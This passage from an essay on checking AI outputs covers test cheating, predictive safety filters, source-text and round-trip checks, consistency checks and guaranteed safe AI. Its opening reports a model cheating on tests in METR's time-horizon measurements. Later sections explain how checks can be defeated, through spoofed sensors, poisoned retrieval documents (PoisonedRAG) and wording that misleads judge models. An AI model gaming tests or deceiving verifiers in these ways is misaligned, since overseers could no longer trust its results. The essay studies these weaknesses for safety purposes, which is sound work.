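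A model can also cheat the tests instead of solving the task. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that its *time horizon* estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts that cheated. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 eight-hour tasks but cheats on 15 of those 60. Its horizon is above eight hours if cheating counts as success, but below eight hours if cheating counts as failure, because its success rate drops to 45%.

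Tests are computable, and they can be independent if the developer keeps them secret and outside the model's reach. Their accuracy varies, and their selectivity depends on inputs that nobody thought to try. Developers can improve selectivity by testing fresh random inputs or formally proving important properties, but a proof still requires somebody to state the right property.

### Predictive safety filters

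A learned controller for a robot or vehicle has a closer equivalent of the forward model, because known dynamics predict what an action will do. Wabersich and Zeilinger use such predictions in a *predictive safety filter*, which sits between the controller and the machine. At each step, it receives the proposed action u_L and solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖²

over a whole plan of actions u₀, u₁, …, subject to these requirements:

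- The states follow the model, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ).
- Every predicted state is safe, and every action is within the machine's limits.
- The plan ends in a state from which a simple backup controller can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still.

The machine carries out only u₀. At the next step, the filter measures the new state and plans again. If the proposed action is already part of a safe plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

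Suppose a cart is at the 10-metre mark and moves at 4 metres per second towards a wall at the 20-metre mark. Every second, the controller can raise or lower the speed by up to 2 metres per second, and the cart then travels at the new speed for one second. The table shows where the cart will be if it makes the proposed change and then brakes as hard as it can.

| Proposed change in speed | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
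|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 | 16 (stopped) |
| +1 | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| +2 | 16 | 20 | 22 (past the wall) |

For a change u between 0 and 2, the cart stops at 16 + 3u. The filter therefore allows any u up to about 1.33 and replaces a proposal of 2 with 1.33.

If a safe plan exists now and the cart carries out its first action, the rest of that plan is still safe one second later. The filter can always fall back on it, so the cart never reaches a state without a safe plan. Like exact correction, this safety argument holds for any weights and any source of proposals, provided the cart starts with a safe plan and the model is correct.

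To allow for model error, the filter leaves a margin. If the cart can travel up to 0.2 metres further than predicted in each of the three seconds it moves, the plan has to stop the cart by 19.4 metres, and the largest allowed change falls to about 1.13. If the real error is 0.5 metres in each second, the cart ends at 20.9 metres even with full braking. Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow for a model learned from data, with an uncertainty that depends on the state and the action. The guarantee then holds only with the probability that the error bound holds.

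The filter also needs the correct current state. If an attacker makes the position sensor read 7 instead of 10, the filter calculates that the cart will stop at 13 + 3u and allows a change of +2. The cart will then pass the wall even if the filter receives the correct position a second later. As with the power grid, an attacker who can alter the measurements may not need to attack the learned component.

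A safety filter meets the first three conditions if its sensors are trustworthy and its error bound is valid, but it is selective only about the constraints its designer wrote down. So a delivery robot can pass the filter at every step and still take the parcel to the wrong house. Exact correction similarly applies only to the measured part.

### Agreement with source texts

For a language model, the closest equivalent to measurements is often a set of documents. If a model summarises a medical trial, a checker can divide the summary into separate claims, find the relevant passages for each, and judge whether they support it. A claim that the treatment reduced deaths by 20% fails if the trial report gives 12%.

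A simple program can check, with practically no error, that a quotation appears word for word in a document. But the check also passes misleading quotations, such as an accurately quoted sentence without the next one, which retracts it. Judging whether a passage supports a paraphrase is more useful, but it usually takes another language model, and nobody has a bound on that model's error. An attacker can search for wording that misleads the judge, just as attackers search for inputs that mislead a learned forward model.

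Whether source documents provide an independent check depends on who can edit them. In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, an attack on systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. They added five malicious texts for each target question to a collection of millions, and the systems gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Checking the answer against the retrieved text would not help here, because the two agree, just as the false ellipses agreed with the perturbed MRI measurements.

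A fixed, trusted collection of source texts prevents this attack, for example when a lawyer checks a summary against a signed contract. The check tests whether the summary is faithful to the contract, but not whether the contract describes events correctly.

### Round-trip checks

Another approach translates an output back into its original form and compares the two. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies this to rules, such as traffic regulations, that a language model has turned into formal logic. The method describes the formal rule in ordinary language, formalises that description, and uses a solver to check whether the two formal versions are logically equivalent.

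In one test with traffic rules, a separate automatic measure found a change of meaning in 5 of the 67 rules that passed (7.5%) and in 13 of the 83 that failed (15.7%). Rules that pass therefore seem less likely to have changed meaning, but with so few rules the gap could be chance. The paper also reports that human judgments of 25 rules agreed with the check. The annotator did not see the solver's verdicts but was one of the authors, and the paper treats the result as a rough indication.

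The solver compares the two formal versions exactly, but both come from a language model. If the model formalises "may not overtake on the left" as "may not overtake", describes the formal rule as "may not overtake", and formalises that description, the two versions match and the solver doesn't detect the error. A false MRI image can pass the cyclic consistency check in the same way. Bastounis and colleagues similarly point out that when a Lean proof is translated back into English, someone still has to show that the back-translation is correct and that it matches the original argument.

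### Logical consistency across answers

Some questions, such as whether an event will happen next year, have no source text to check the answers against, but the answers can still contradict one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used such contradictions to find mistakes in tasks where people cannot easily judge the answer. They found that a strong chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast sports records that went up and down over time, although a record can only improve. They also found that an AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after they added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

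If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the right one. Paleka and colleagues (2025) used this to score forecasts by how much money a trader could make by betting against them. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. A trader who sells a bet on each for 60 cents collects 1.20 dollars and pays out at most one dollar, gaining at least 20 cents whoever wins. Across the language models they tested, more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

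That correlation comes from models that nobody had tuned to pass the check. A model can pass it perfectly without using any information about the candidates. If it gives each candidate in a two-person race a 50% chance, no bet at those odds guarantees a profit.

A model's answers can be consistent with one another even if they are all wrong. Suppose it answers ten independent yes-or-no questions, and compound questions built from them, such as "are the first two both true?". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer the ten questions, and each gives a consistent set if the model derives the compound answers logically. Only one of these sets is correct, and one gets all ten questions wrong.

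A trusted answer to one question halves the number of possible sets, so trusted answers to r questions leave 2^(10−r). Each trusted answer works like a real measurement, while the logical relations only restrict which of the remaining answers can occur together. Consistency checks can be computed with exact logic, but on their own they fail the independence condition because they compare the model's answers with each other.

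Asking a model the same question repeatedly has a similar limit. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's answers often vary in meaning when it is making something up, so variation is a useful warning. But they note that this check misses errors the model makes consistently, for example because it learned them from its training data. Repetition also failed to expose the MRI network's error, because the network returned nearly the same false anatomy all ten times.

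There is less evidence on attacks here than there is for images. Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions that expose contradictions and found more serious failures than random sampling did. That search tried to make the model inconsistent, whereas an attacker who wants people to believe a false claim would try to make the model's related answers agree with it. A single planted fact may cause contradictions that the check can find, but an attacker could plant several documents that tell a coherent false story. The experiments on contradictions do not show how difficult that would be.

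### Guaranteed safe AI

An agent that acts in the open world may send messages, buy goods or run laboratory equipment, so its designer has no single equation for what an action will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), proposes to build a substitute from three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
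- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the agent satisfies the specification in the world model.

The design extends the safety filter to less familiar environments. The world model replaces f, the specification replaces the list of safe states, and a proof replaces the search for a safe plan. If the world model is probabilistic, the proof gives an upper bound on the probability of harm.

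The accuracy of that limit depends on the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that harm has a probability of at most ε in the model, and the model's probability for any event differs from the real one by at most δ. The real probability of harm is then at most

ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million but the model omits a kind of accident that happens 1% of the time, δ is at least 1% and the bound is above 1%. Small errors also accumulate, so a model that is off by one in a million at each step can be off by 1% after 10,000 steps.

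Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the lack of an adequate model is the main obstacle. A proof applies only to a mathematical model of the world, and he doubts that anyone can build sufficiently complete models of systems such as the human body or measure their current state in enough detail. Modelling is harder still when an agent deals with people, because its messages can change what they want and do. The imaging results support the concern, since a correction learned from examples was least reliable on inputs unlike those examples.

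Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't need to be complete. The safety filter was designed for the worst case within a margin, without predicting exactly where the cart would stop, and a world model can similarly allow for every outcome that can't be ruled out. This works if the margin is wide enough to include the true outcome and narrow enough to leave the agent something useful to do. Both are possible for a cart on a track, but if an agent negotiates with strangers and its model allows for every plausible reaction, there might be no action that can be proved safe.

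A designer can also compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup when they disagree. This check uses real measurements, but it comes too late if the first disagreement is the disaster. An attacker who can alter the sensors may also make the readings match the predictions.

The specification, like the statement of a theorem, may not mean what people intended. An instruction such as "do not harm anyone" has no agreed mathematical form, and an agent can satisfy a narrower version while doing something its writers would have forbidden. Supporters expect AI systems to help write both specifications and proofs. Help with proofs is more plausible than it was in 2024, since a model produced the hundreds of results in OpenAI's manuscripts, many of which have Lean proofs. But people still have to check that the formal statements mean what they should, and the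 reversed quantifiers in the theorem about maxima show how easily a statement can become trivial.

These objections are weaker in narrow, well-understood domains. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, in 2024 to develop the approach. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to produce verified solutions with them, and demonstrate the results in applications such as managing electricity grids.

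A power grid is a favourable case because engineers already have equations for it and its operators can state many of their safety limits as numbers. But the proof would still start from an estimate of the grid's current state. If an attack on the meters went undetected, that estimate could be wrong, and the proof, though valid, would not apply to the real grid.
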